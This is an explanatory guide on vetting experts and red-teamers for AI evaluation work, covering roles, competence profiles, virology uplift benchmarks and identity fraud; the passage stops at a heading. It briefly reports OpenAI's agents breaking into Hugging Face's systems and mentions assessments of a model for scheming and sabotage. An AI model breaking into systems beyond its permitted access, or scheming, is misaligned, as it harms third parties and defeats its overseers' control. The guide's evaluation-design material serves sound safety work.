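# Vetting domain experts and red-teamers for AI evaluation work

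## What experts do in AI evaluations and what vetting must establish

An AI evaluation is a test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. The most common kind is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets a developer compare models with each other or with people on the same work. Benchmarks have well-known weaknesses. In *Reality Check*, Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) point out that test material can leak into training data and inflate scores, that benchmarks lag behind new abilities, and that a fixed set can hide failures that appear only once people use the system.

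Partly for those reasons, developers also pay people to examine models by hand. Much of this work is called red teaming, a term from computer security, where a team imitates a realistic attacker to find a system's weak points. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, defines the AI version in *What is Red Teaming?* as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" for harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and threats to infrastructure. Practice is looser than this definition suggests. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods. Some stated no requirement for participants' expertise, some used crowdworkers, and some used licensed professionals or security practitioners.

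A domain expert is someone an organisation hires for knowledge of a subject other than AI, such as virology, network security or psychiatry. A red-teamer is someone hired to make a model or its safeguards fail, so that others can fix or count the failures. Vetting means checking these people's identity, competence, judgement and trustworthiness, before they start and while they work. It matters because their mistakes affect the evaluation's results, and someone who sees only the final score can't tell whether an answer marked wrong was the model's error or an error by the person who wrote the answer key.

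### How outside testing grew

OpenAI has used outside red-teamers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). The larger effort began in August 2022, when the company started recruiting for GPT-4. It took on 41 researchers and industry professionals in fields including chemistry, biological risk, cybersecurity, nuclear risk, law and healthcare. The Frontier Model Forum's account lists only one selection criterion, prior research or experience in the risk area, which amounts to vetting people by their track record. That same summer Beth Barnes, who later founded the evaluation group METR, left OpenAI, partly because she felt a neutral third party should be developing evaluations, TIME reported.

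In 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours over six months with top biosecurity experts, who judged how much its model could help someone cause biological harm. Anthropic had to teach them to jailbreak the model, or get round its refusals, because this skill is separate from expertise in biosecurity.

OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, also from 2023, replaced some of the one-off selection before each launch with a standing group of people the company could call on when their subject came up, in some cases for as little as five to ten hours a year. OpenAI sought people in fields from chemistry to child safety and did not require experience with AI. Its published criteria included demonstrated expertise or experience in a relevant domain, no conflicts of interest, diversity of background and location, and fluency in more than one language, but none covered how well a candidate judges a model's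 output.

Organisations then took on a larger role alongside individuals. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI Safety Institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers, and said third-party assessors had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates. When a developer hires an organisation, that organisation presumably takes on some of the vetting of individuals.

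The present arrangements took shape after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix findings before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as groups that would work inside the company. The material OpenAI is offering them includes model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

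How much of it each group will see is in dispute. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that in many cases OpenAI approves each member of the research teams. A company has legitimate security reasons to check who gets access, but it could also use that power to keep out a competent critic, so it matters who does the vetting and on what stated grounds.

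### Probing a model and attacking its safeguards

OpenAI's post *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's external testing into three forms. One is independent evaluation, in which an outside team uses its own methods to assess a capability. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page lists a recent example, a July 2026 assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception, sabotage and scheming (covertly pursuing a goal of its own).

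In a methodology review, outsiders examine the developer's methods and results and recommend changes. OpenAI used one when it tested whether a malicious actor could retrain gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, to a high level of biological or cyber capability. Few groups outside the major laboratories can run the large-scale experiments this required, so the reviewers spent several weeks reading the evidence instead of repeating the work. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a newer case, a six-week on-site review of the company's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.

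The remaining form is subject-matter expert probing, in which specialists try the model on realistic tasks from their own field and report through structured surveys. OpenAI used a panel of such specialists to assess how far a model could help a novice in biology. It distinguishes this probing from red teaming because red teaming aims to stress-test specific safeguards and supply data for building further evaluations.

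The distinction between domain experts and red-teamers is useful for vetting because they test different things. OpenAI's biology panel worked with a "helpful-only" model, which answers any request, including harmful ones, so the panel only had to judge how good the help was. A red-teamer who extracts a forbidden answer has shown that a safeguard failed, but may not know whether the answer is correct.

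Job titles don't reliably reflect the difference, though. Ahmad and colleagues, writing for OpenAI a year earlier, listed domain expertise for risk assessment as one of four goals of red teaming, along with stress-testing safeguards, finding new risks and independent assessment. Anthropic called its biosecurity work red teaming, although it was largely capability probing. An organisation that advertises for "a red-teamer" therefore has to specify which job it means.

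### The roles, and how the wrong person spoils the result

People in this work do seven recurring jobs: they write test items, review them, grade answers, take the test to provide a human baseline, probe capabilities, attack safeguards, and review methods. One person may do several of these. Feffer and colleagues found some exercises in which participants only wrote prompts, and others that separated prompting, judging and reporting.

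A test writer supplies each question and its answer key. If the key is wrong for 10 of 100 questions, a model that knows the whole subject scores 90, and a model that shares the writer's misconceptions gets credit for them. In a test of dangerous knowledge, the lower score makes a capable model look safer than it is. Reviewers are supposed to catch these errors, but a reviewer who doesn't know the subject will miss them and may also remove hard but sound questions because they look wrong, which makes the test easier and inflates scores.

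Graders score answers that are too open-ended for an answer key. A grader with shallow knowledge gives full marks to a fluent answer that would fail in practice, which overstates the danger, or marks down a correct answer that takes an unfamiliar route, which leaves the danger unrecorded. Ahmad and colleagues warn that as models improve, people will need more knowledge to judge an output's risk correctly, so someone who graded last year's model well may not be qualified to grade this year's.

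A human baseline is the score that people get on the same test as the model. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemistry and biology evaluations, notes that expert-level human performance often serves as the threshold for high competence. If the experts are weak or are working outside their specialty, the threshold drops and a mediocre model can clear it. The standard therefore requires a report to give the number of participants and their qualifications, and it warns that small samples make baselines noisy.

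Benchmark builders have tried several ways to keep the baseline honest:

- *SciPredict* (2026), a test of whether models can predict the outcomes of scientific experiments, used one group of experts to build the questions and another to sit them. Of the second group 74.4% held doctorates, and the organisers still matched each person's specialty to the subfield of the questions.
- *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement, recruited 24 people whose research experience bore directly on their tasks. It paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, gave every task to at least two, and took the best attempt as the baseline.
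- *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes something quite different, a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, because its authors want to compare AI systems with people in general.

A sample of chemistry professors would be wrong for that last purpose, because whether a participant is suitable depends on the claim the baseline has to support.

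The typical mistake in probing is to read too much into one frightening paragraph. Anthropic writes in the Forum's paper that a single alarming output is not enough to cause real-world harm, and that a model has to be precise and reliable across a whole range of tasks before it adds substantially to the risk. A prober who knows only part of that range can exaggerate the danger, or can miss it by not recognising that an ordinary-looking answer has supplied the knowledge most people lack.

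When a red-teamer reports that nothing broke, the report alone doesn't show whether the safeguard was strong or the red-teamer was weak. Google DeepMind acknowledges in its case study in the Forum's paper that the results of manual testing vary with the tester's creativity, which could lead to critical oversights.

Methods reviewers handle fewer results than the other experts described here, but each of their errors can affect more results, since a flawed procedure they approve will be used many times. They can also promise more than an evaluation can deliver. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, considers the science too young for independent evaluations to certify a system as safe.

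### Four questions about a candidate

An organisation needs separate answers to four questions:

1. Is this person who they claim to be?
2. Do they know this specific risk?
3. Does their judgement hold in working conditions?
4. Can they be trusted with access?

Vetting must establish relevant experience separately from identity and credentials, because a real professor with a real publication record may never have done the task central to the evaluation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review, gave one developer 10% for its commitments on open-ended external red teaming. The developer had made a broad claim to a "strong network" of red-teamers with "deep subject matter expertise", and the reviewers wanted it to specify the external team's methods and expertise.

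Vetting needs to assess judgement separately because evaluators often work in poor conditions. A source in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) said that testing windows are short and technical access is limited because companies let evaluators in voluntarily. Mother Jones reported that the three researchers who investigated OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed a large part of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Experts working in those conditions have to notice when a plausible summary is false, and a degree is no evidence that they can.

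Giving even a clearly competent tester access to a model can create risks for others as well as for the developer. Ahmad and colleagues observe that a jailbreak that isn't yet widely known can speed up misuse if it leaks, and that early access to a model may give a tester an unfair advantage in research or business.

### False pass and false rejection

Every check can admit an unsuitable candidate (a false pass) or turn away a suitable one (a false rejection). Raising a check's pass mark generally reduces false passes and increases false rejections.

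The number of unsuitable people admitted depends heavily on who applies. Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are suitable, and a test passes 80% of the suitable and 20% of the rest (invented but plausible figures). Then 16 suitable and 16 unsuitable people pass. Half of those admitted are unsuitable, even though the test classified 80% of applicants correctly. If the organisation raises the pass mark so that only half of the suitable and 5% of the rest pass, it admits 10 suitable people and 4 unsuitable ones, but it also rejects 10 people it needed. In a specialty with a few dozen practitioners, that may be too many to lose.

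Whether it is worse to admit a weak applicant or reject a good one depends on the role. One weak red-teamer among twenty does little harm, because the campaign keeps every break anyone finds. Rejecting an applicant with an unusual approach may lose a finding nobody else would have made. Schwartz and colleagues note that members of the public with no adversarial training can find failures that experts don't anticipate, for instance across languages and cultures. It therefore makes sense to set a fairly low skill bar for red-teamers. The bar should be higher for people who write answer keys, because a bad key distorts every score computed from it, while rejecting a good writer causes some delay and loses some questions.

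Which vetting errors matter most for a human baseline depends on how the baseline is calculated. If it is an average, each weak participant lowers it. *TasteVal* uses the best attempt at each task, so a weak participant does no harm as long as someone else does well on that task, but wrongly rejecting the strongest candidate lowers the baseline.

This leniency doesn't extend to access. An organisation can drop a poor red-teamer after a week and lose only the week's pay, but it can't make someone forget a working method of bypassing a safeguard. It may well want to be lenient about a candidate's skill but strict about their trustworthiness, which it can do only if it scores the two separately.

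## Turning a risk into a list of required skills

Before an organisation can ask whether a candidate knows a specific risk, it has to write down what knowing that risk involves. A competence profile is a written list of what a person in a given role must know and be able to do, with the evidence that would prove each item. Without one, recruiters tend to compare whatever is easy to compare between CVs, mostly degrees and job titles, which describe a field rather than a task.

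### From threat model to profile

The profile starts from a threat model, a statement of who might cause which harm, by what steps and with what help from the AI model. "Biological risk" is too broad to be a threat model. A trained scientist who wants to save time and a beginner who has never worked in a laboratory would ask the AI model for different things. An expert who can tell that an answer would save the scientist a week may not know whether the beginner could follow it.

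According to Ahmad and colleagues, OpenAI decides which threat models and open questions matter for a given model, then chooses testers to match. Ideally, each area of testing has its own motivating questions, of the form "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?" In the natural sciences, OpenAI wants to know where a model changes the speed, accuracy or cost of a piece of work, or the expertise it requires. In medicine, its questions include whether answers have become more overconfident and whether the model invents more citations. These questions call for different people. A working chemist knows how much time and skill a job normally takes. A clinician knows which overconfident answers a patient might act on, but a medical librarian could check the citations just as well.

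Because the skills needed depend on a model's risks, the group of red-teamers changes from one model to the next. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading images and biased depictions mattered more.

The paper covers only areas and questions, so an organisation still has to work out which skills each question requires. It can begin by listing the decisions the expert will have to make in the evaluation, each worded so that it has an answer. "Would this advice have rescued the failed experiment?" is such a decision, but "Assess biological risk" isn't. One job title can cover several of these decisions. One of Anthropic's system cards (the documents in which a developer reports a model's tests) lists virology questions with images, a trial of help with virology protocols, computational biology tasks and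 expert red teaming as separate biological evaluations, and a person who suits one of these may not suit the others.

For each decision, the organisation then works out what somebody would need to have learned or done to get it right. Any diligent person can look up some of that knowledge in books, but some of it is tacit, meaning people acquire it by doing the work and can't easily put it into words.

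An item is essential if a person who lacked it could give a wrong verdict that nobody later in the process would catch. Anything else is at most useful. A doctorate usually isn't essential, because people can reach the right verdict without one. Experience with AI models usually isn't either, because an organisation can teach it. Some items are essential to the group but not to each member, and the profile should mark them that way, or it will require a combination of skills that no one person has.

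Finally, the organisation writes down what would count as proof for each essential item. It should do this before seeing any candidates, because otherwise the standard is likely to shift to fit whoever made a good impression. Legal definitions of a qualified evaluator may set a minimum, but they can't supply this list.

It takes an expert to know which skills to require of an expert. OpenAI's practice suggests a way around this problem. Its internal teams choose the first priorities because they have seen the early results, and outside experts then narrow or widen the areas of testing. Similarly, staff can write the threat model, ask two or three practitioners to draft the decisions, and revise the profile after seeing where people get stuck in a few trial cases.

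### A worked example: does a model help a novice in the laboratory?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model materially helps a novice with laboratory work in virology. The developer's threat model might describe a person with a general education, no experience of complex experiments and no expert colleagues, who has internet access and several weeks with the model. The harm is that this person could then do work that used to need a trained scientist. The developer also needs to define "materially", for instance as novices with the model completing a type of task that novices without it rarely complete.

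The threat model also has to state what the novice already has, because only help beyond that counts. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult computer-based biology tasks. Some novices had access to several language models, and others had only the internet. Access to models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and novices with models did better on seven of the eight benchmarks. The exception was a virology design task, on which novices with models scored 53% and those without scored 58%. The researchers suspect that the advantage disappeared because they had given everyone the key published paper, so nobody had to find it. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so this is weak evidence, but the explanation is plausible.

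Once the threat model is fixed, the evaluation needs answers to about six questions. The table shows which ones an epidemiologist, a computational biologist and a bench virologist could be expected to answer. The entries are inferences from what each job normally involves, and an individual may know more or less than their job title suggests.

| Decision | Epidemiologist (studies how disease spreads in populations) | Computational biologist (analyses and designs biological data on a computer) | Bench virologist (does experiments with viruses) |
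|---|---|---|---|
| Would success at this task bring serious harm closer? | Yes, as regards spread and severity | Rarely | In part, as regards the laboratory work |
| Is the computational part of the answer right? | Only the statistics | Yes | Often can't tell |
| Would the advice work at the bench? | No | No, without bench experience | Yes, for methods they have used |
| Would a beginner notice what is wrong or missing? | No | For software | Yes, if they have trained beginners |
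| Could the beginner have found the same help elsewhere? | For public health data | For software and databases | For laboratory methods |
| Is the difference between people with and without the model real? | Yes | Often | Not reliably |

It is easy to hire an epidemiologist for this job by mistake, because "infectious disease expert" seems to cover all six rows. The epidemiologist needs a bench virologist's help with the central question of whether the advice would work. But the epidemiologist can design a fair comparison between two groups of people and say how many participants it needs, which the virologist may not be able to do.

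The computational biologist would typically mistake success on the computer for success in the laboratory. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which covers the company's first open-weight model, includes a DNA design task that software marks. Beam passed 82% of its completed attempts. The company cautions that passing doesn't establish that anyone could assemble the result in a laboratory. Someone with bench experience has to judge whether they could.

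The bench virologist comes closest to meeting the requirements but has a less obvious weakness. Virologists who conclude that a model's answer would work have judged how much it would help a virologist, and novices get less out of the same model. On a test of molecular biology, Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone scored 49%, while novices who used models scored 25%. Asking novices whether the model helped doesn't solve the problem, because those who had models and said they were completely certain of an answer were right only about 45% of the time. The judge therefore has to know how beginners misread instructions, and a virologist who has trained students is more likely to know that than one who has only worked with experienced colleagues.

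A competence profile for the main judge, and for the people who fill the gaps, could then look like this:

| Requirement | Status | What would count as proof |
|---|---|---|
| Recent hands-on work with the type of method in the test | Essential | A dated account of their own part in the work, which a former colleague confirms |
| Diagnosing failed experiments | Essential | Correct diagnoses of unseen cases from the same type of work |
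| Predicting where beginners go wrong | Essential | Predictions that match the errors in real novices' answers |
| Knowing what a web search would turn up | Essential if no group works without the model, otherwise useful | A timed search on sample questions |
| Checking computational designs | Essential to the panel | A second person finds the faults in a sample design |
| Planning and analysing the comparison | Essential to the panel | A second person finds the flaw in a sample study plan |
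| Doctorate, publications or senior post | Useful for finding candidates | Not sufficient for any row above |

A distinguished virologist who moved into management fifteen years ago might fail the first row, and a laboratory technician without a doctorate might pass it. Whether the organisation should prefer the technician depends on how well experience with the particular work predicts performance.

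### How far expertise carries

The older evidence on this comes from GPQA, a 2023 set of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and tried to make them impossible to answer with a search engine. Other people who held or were pursuing doctorates in the relevant field then answered them, as did highly skilled people from other fields. *Sanity Checks*, a 2026 paper on detecting errors in long answers, gives the results.

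*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that the specialists got 65% of the questions right, while the outsiders got 34%, even with unrestricted use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. Random guessing would score 25%. If everyone guessed when they didn't know an answer, the specialists knew about 53% of the answers and the outsiders about 12%.

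The real gap between fields is probably smaller than this. The question writers set out to defeat web searches, which accounts for some of the outsiders' failure. The specialists' score is also imperfect. Nori and colleagues note in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) that it rises to 74% after discounting errors the specialists identified themselves. And because the comparison is between broad fields, it shows that a good physicist with a search engine is a poor substitute for a biologist, but not whether one biologist can replace another.

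GPQA is now mainly of historical interest as a test of models. The best model scored 39% in 2023, and models passed the expert range within about a year. By June 2026 the leading models scored around 94% on its 198-question Diamond subset. Diamond contains only questions that both specialist validators answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong, so using it to compare specialists with outsiders would be circular.

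The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) covers a much narrower field. SecureBio, an organisation that works on preventing pandemics, recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and nearly six years on average. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* reports that 68 of them contributed over 500 questions about practical laboratory problems. Other experts reviewed and edited the questions double-blind, and SecureBio removed those that non-experts could answer by searching the web. Of the 322 questions that remained, 221 include an image. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the questions often rely explicitly on tacit knowledge.

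To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists questions matched to their declared specialities. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use anything except language models and colleagues, and averaged 22.1%.

Someone can know a good deal and still score 22%, because each question offers four to ten statements and a person scores only by selecting every correct one and no incorrect one. Someone who judges 80% of individual statements correctly, with independent errors, would get a six-statement question entirely right only 0.8⁶, or about 26%, of the time. The score does suggest that a virologist working alone, even on a preferred subject, will often get some part of a practical problem wrong.

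The test has weaknesses as a study of expertise. The virologists chose their own specialities, and some may have overstated them. The answer key is the consensus of a few virologists, and SecureBio noticed some cases in which models consistently disagreed with it. More importantly, the published comparison doesn't include the same virologists' scores outside their specialities, so it can't show how much worse they would do in a neighbouring one. In the closest comparison, from Zhang and colleagues, novices scored 5.1% on this test with the internet alone, against 22.2% for experts. But the ten novices who took the written tests came from subjects such as English and philosophy, so their scores don't show how a virologist would do outside their speciality. An organisation could measure the difference itself by giving candidates some cases from their declared speciality and some from a neighbouring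 one.

It should also be careful about borrowing a pass mark. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio, nearly twice the figure for the published test. A candidate who scored 30% would be above the published test's average but below the model card's.

Models now score well above the virologists on these questions. In 2025 OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions matched to each of them. SecureBio released a revised version with 279 questions in July 2026. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on the 107 questions that need no image, and the best, GLM-5.2, scored 56.4%, against 21.1% for experts. That comparison leaves out the closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Refusals can also hide a model's ability. SecureBio found that Opus 4 and GPT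 5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions on two related biology tests.

None of these scores measures whether anyone can carry out the work, so the worked example still needs a bench virologist. But the scores weaken the case for relying on just one virologist. SecureBio interprets its results as showing that individual experts are worse than it had expected at finding the answer that experts collectively agree on.

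### One person or a panel

OpenAI has some direct evidence that pooling experts' answers helps. It asked 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience to find the errors in common laboratory procedures. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus scored 54%.

But pooling helps only if the members are competent to answer the question. Suppose three bench virologists each judge correctly 80% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. Now replace two of them with people who can only guess at bench work, such as the epidemiologist and the computational biologist. The majority is then right 65% of the time, which is worse than asking the remaining virologist alone. (The numbers are invented, but similar ones give the same pattern.) A mixed panel should therefore assign each decision to the members whose profile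 covers it, rather than average everyone's opinion on everything.

Some decisions are hard to split between experts. To judge whether a beginner would notice a mistake, one person has to see the mistake and know how beginners read. If a virologist handles one half and a teacher the other, each may assume that the other has covered the difficult part. Live probing raises a similar problem because the tester has to recognise a half-right answer in time to ask the next question. In these cases one person should have all the skills, even if the search takes longer. Using a single expert also means fewer people see sensitive material, although a panel can limit each member's access to what their own decisions require.

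A panel is the better choice when the skills rarely occur together, as with bench virology and trial design, or when the evaluation covers many kinds of user. Ahmad and colleagues say that a group of testers may need to vary in education, gender, age, location and languages as well as professional background. The red-teamers who tested GPT-4o's speech features had a range of voices and accents that no linguistics qualification would have supplied. This range gave OpenAI material for checking whether the model worked equally well for different speakers.

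Professional knowledge can also be a poor guide to how users will react. *Organization Matters* (Ren, Cheon and Li, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people in China who did red teaming or closely related work. One was an engineer on an AI therapy product whose company had brought in psychologists. He said their assessment questionnaires were sound, but users were often confused or dissatisfied when an AI sent them, and the team eventually shortened them. Another interviewee cited a company survey suggesting that older people who receive one false AI-generated alert are unlikely to trust the technology again. Several testers claimed to take the user's point of view but gave vague and inconsistent answers when asked whom they were trying to protect. These accounts come from a small group of mostly young men, so they can't show how common the problem is, but they do give a reason not to let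 a psychologist stand in for patients, or a public affairs specialist for voters.

Language, regional and lived knowledge can go into a competence profile just as laboratory skill can, as long as the organisation starts from a decision the expert will have to make. "Native speaker", like other credentials, doesn't guarantee the skill that decision requires. Someone who left a country twenty years ago may speak the language perfectly and miss a new slang term for a drug or an ethnic group. A better entry would be "can tell whether teenagers in this region would read this phrase as a joke or a threat", tested with sample cases. Several people who live there should decide the correct answers, because one person's experience may be unusual. For lived experience, such as of an eating disorder, an organisation could recruit through a patient group and ask people what they are willing to judge,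 without demanding medical records.

People recruited because a harm affects them may also find the material harder to look at. Ahmad and colleagues warn that red teaming can cause psychological harm, especially to members of marginalised groups, and recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. So the profile should say what kind of content the role involves, so candidates can turn down the role before testing.

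## Checking identity, records and references

Most of the proof listed in a competence profile comes from the candidate, as a CV, a list of papers and the names of referees. The organisation therefore has to confirm that the person is real, that the record is theirs and that they did the work it describes. It makes sense to check identity first, because a university can truthfully confirm a doctorate that belongs to someone other than the candidate.

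### Identity

An identity check compares an official document with the face of the person presenting it and the name on the application. A match makes it likely that the candidate is the person on the document, but it isn't evidence that they know virology.

Firms that recruit specialists remotely now regularly encounter impostors. Hoffman (2026), in *Demand for AI experts brings deepfakes and chatbot impostors*, reported in October on expert networks, which sell clients time with specialists. Investors were competing for anyone who knew about AI, according to the head of one network, GLG, and the money had attracted impostors. Some used deepfakes, which are AI-generated or AI-altered images and voices. The networks are trying extra screening and identity checks with questions meant to trip up an AI avatar. Firms that supply evaluators probably face the same problem, because they also recruit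 strangers remotely for short pieces of work.

Arena, a company that runs a platform for evaluating AI models, believes it has interviewed candidates who didn't exist. StartupCafe, drawing on Business Insider, reported in 2026 that some applicants passed all of Arena's technical interviews and then vanished when the company tried to hire them. Arena's engineers had taken them for real people, but the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said they were AI. He didn't explain how Arena knew, and the company gave no details that would let anyone check. The interviewees could have been avatars run entirely by software, people who had altered their faces and voices, or real people reading out a chatbot's answers. The last explanation is quite plausible, since 13% of candidates in a Gartner survey admitted to using chatbots during live interviews, according to The Straits Times' *Job hunters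 are using AI to cheat in interviews*. An identity check could expose an avatar or an altered face, but it wouldn't catch a real person using a chatbot.

The evidence is much better for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs under false or stolen identities to earn money for the regime. The FBI's *North Korean IT Workers Conducting Data Extortion* (2025) warned that they had used face-swapping software in video interviews, and that some had copied their employers' code and demanded a ransom for it. In June 2025 the US Justice Department announced an operation across 16 states against the networks behind them. According to StartupCafe, North Koreans had obtained jobs at more than 100 American companies, and investigators seized about 200 computers. Many of the workers relied on "laptop farms", where a helper in the United States received the company's laptop and let someone abroad control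 it, so the employer saw a computer connecting from an American address.

A security engineer's job is a more obvious target for these workers than a virologist's, but they use two routes that also lead into red teaming. FBI guidance from July 2025 describes contract IT work as a common way in, and in 2023 the FBI advised employers not to recruit freelancers directly through online IT competitions. An organisation that finds its red-teamers through open jailbreaking contests has evidence of skill but may not know who demonstrated it.

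The FBI recommends verifying a remote worker's identity during interviews, at onboarding and throughout employment. One check isn't enough because a different person can step in at each stage:

- **At interview**, a more capable stand-in may answer the questions. StartupCafe cites another Gartner survey, of 3,000 candidates in 2025, in which 6% admitted that they had posed as someone else or sent someone else in their place.
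- **At onboarding**, the person who collects the account may not be the person who earned it. FBI guidance from May 2024 lists attending virtual interviews and meetings among the services that American helpers provided.
- **During the work**, a genuine expert may hand the account to somebody else. Waugh (2026), in *Journalist response platform plays 'whack-a-mole' against AI deluge of PR content*, describes this at Qwoted, a service that connects journalists with experts. Some business owners gave their accounts to assistants, who answered journalists' questions with ChatGPT.

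If a virologist did the same with a set of grading tasks, the organisation would be recording verdicts from someone it had not vetted. To catch this, it needs to check at each stage that it is dealing with the same person. It could keep a picture from the interview, with the candidate's consent, compare it with the person who appears at onboarding, and later hold short unannounced video calls about work the person has recently handed in.

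Comparing candidates with each other can expose frauds that checking each one carefully might miss. ITPro's *Fake North Korean IT workers are rampant* reports cases from Huntress, a security company that found at least five North Korean operatives whom companies had hired in 2026. Two supposedly unrelated new hires had identity documents from the same police station, issued one day apart. Someone had photographed both documents on the same iPhone within eight minutes. *We posted a job. Then came the AI slop* (Losowsky, 2026) reports that phone numbers and email addresses recurred under different names among more than 400 applications that The Markup, a news site, received within 12 hours of advertising for an engineer.

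Unscripted questions help too. One of Losowsky's candidates, who claimed to live in Morrisville, North Carolina, said it felt freezing there on a day when it was 82°F (28°C). The Pragmatic Engineer's *AI fakers* reports that Vidoc Security nearly made an offer to an impostor before his back story raised too many questions. The next time the team was suspicious, it confronted the candidate on the call and recorded it. The newsletter advises employers to have applicants turn off video filters, and to get firm proof of identity before making any offer.

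But interviewers who rely on their suspicions will also reject real people. *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026) reports a study in which 90% of recruiters admitted to turning away real candidates they took for AI, though this figure doesn't show what share of candidates they wrongly rejected. People who are nervous or working in a second language can easily sound scripted, and losing them would harm an evaluation that needs speakers of many languages. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises employers to apply the same screening to everyone in similar roles and to document objective signs, such as inconsistent identity data or unexplained changes of location. If a candidate gives a strange answer about the weather, it is better to ask for more proof than to reject them.

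Meeting in person settles most doubts about deepfakes. Arena is considering requiring new employees to collect their laptops at the office, and The Next Web reports that 72% of recruiting leaders now hold at least one stage in person to counter AI-assisted fraud. It also notes that candidates who can't travel lose out first. For a specialty with a few dozen practitioners worldwide, an organisation could instead ask a university or partner near the candidate to check their identity document and face. Neither arrangement prevents a real person from passing the check and later giving the laptop to someone else.

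### Degrees, licences and publications

The organisation checks a degree by asking the university, using contact details it has found for itself. The FBI also advises contacting schools and former employers directly, according to KnowBe4's *FBI Issues Guidance on Thwarting North Korea's Fraudulent IT Schemes* (2025). A positive reply proves that someone with that name, and ideally that date of birth, earned the degree, but not that the candidate is that person or has done any relevant work since.

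A forged certificate should fail this check, unless the organisation calls a phone number the forger supplied. A degree from a college that sells them can pass, because the college will confirm it, so the organisation also has to look up whether the institution is recognised. Foreign degrees often take longer to confirm. The FBI notes that North Korean workers often claim to have studied outside the United States, but many real scientists did study outside it, so the sensible response is to allow more time.

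A licence register has the advantage of being current. A medical register can show whether a psychiatrist may practise today and, in some countries, whether a regulator has restricted or disciplined them. The organisation should ask about every country where the person has practised, since a problem in one may not appear in another's register. But a licence certifies only that someone meets a profession's minimum standard. It won't show whether a psychiatrist has ever treated a teenager with an eating disorder, which may be what the evaluation needs. Many people in this work, including virologists and most red-teamers, don't need a licence. Someone can also pass a register check by using a licensed person's name and number, both of which may be public.

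Publications are more relevant to the task, but they are easy to misattribute because a CV can include papers by someone with the same name. A simple way to connect a candidate with a publication record is to email the address on the university's own website and ask for a reply. This would also catch someone who has copied a real professor's CV, unless they have taken over the professor's email account.

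Even a genuine author may have contributed little to the part of a paper that matters. Laboratory papers often have a dozen authors, of whom perhaps two did the experiments. Others may have supplied samples, statistics or funding, and some people get their names on papers as a favour or by paying. Many journals now print a statement of each author's contribution, but the categories are broad and the authors write it themselves.

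The organisation can choose one method or figure in a paper and ask the candidate how it came about, including why they used one control rather than another and what went wrong the first time. It can then put the same questions to a co-author and compare the answers. Someone who did the work will usually remember failures that were never published, while someone who only read the paper will struggle to explain anything beyond what it reports.

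Experts in security or defence may have little work they can show. Losowsky found that suspect candidates often cited confidentiality agreements when he asked about their experience, but many real security researchers would have to give the same answer. A former colleague may be able to confirm the type of work without giving details. If no one can, the organisation can leave the record blank and rely on a practical test. It shouldn't count an unverifiable project as experience or as evidence of dishonesty.

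Press appearances are weaker evidence than any of these. Waugh describes a finance expert who had appeared in well-known outlets dozens of times but failed Qwoted's verification. Qwoted's chief executive, Dan Simon, also complained of real experts with fake expertise. Such people would pass an identity check, and only comparing their record with the subject they claim to know would reveal the problem.

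### Employers and referees

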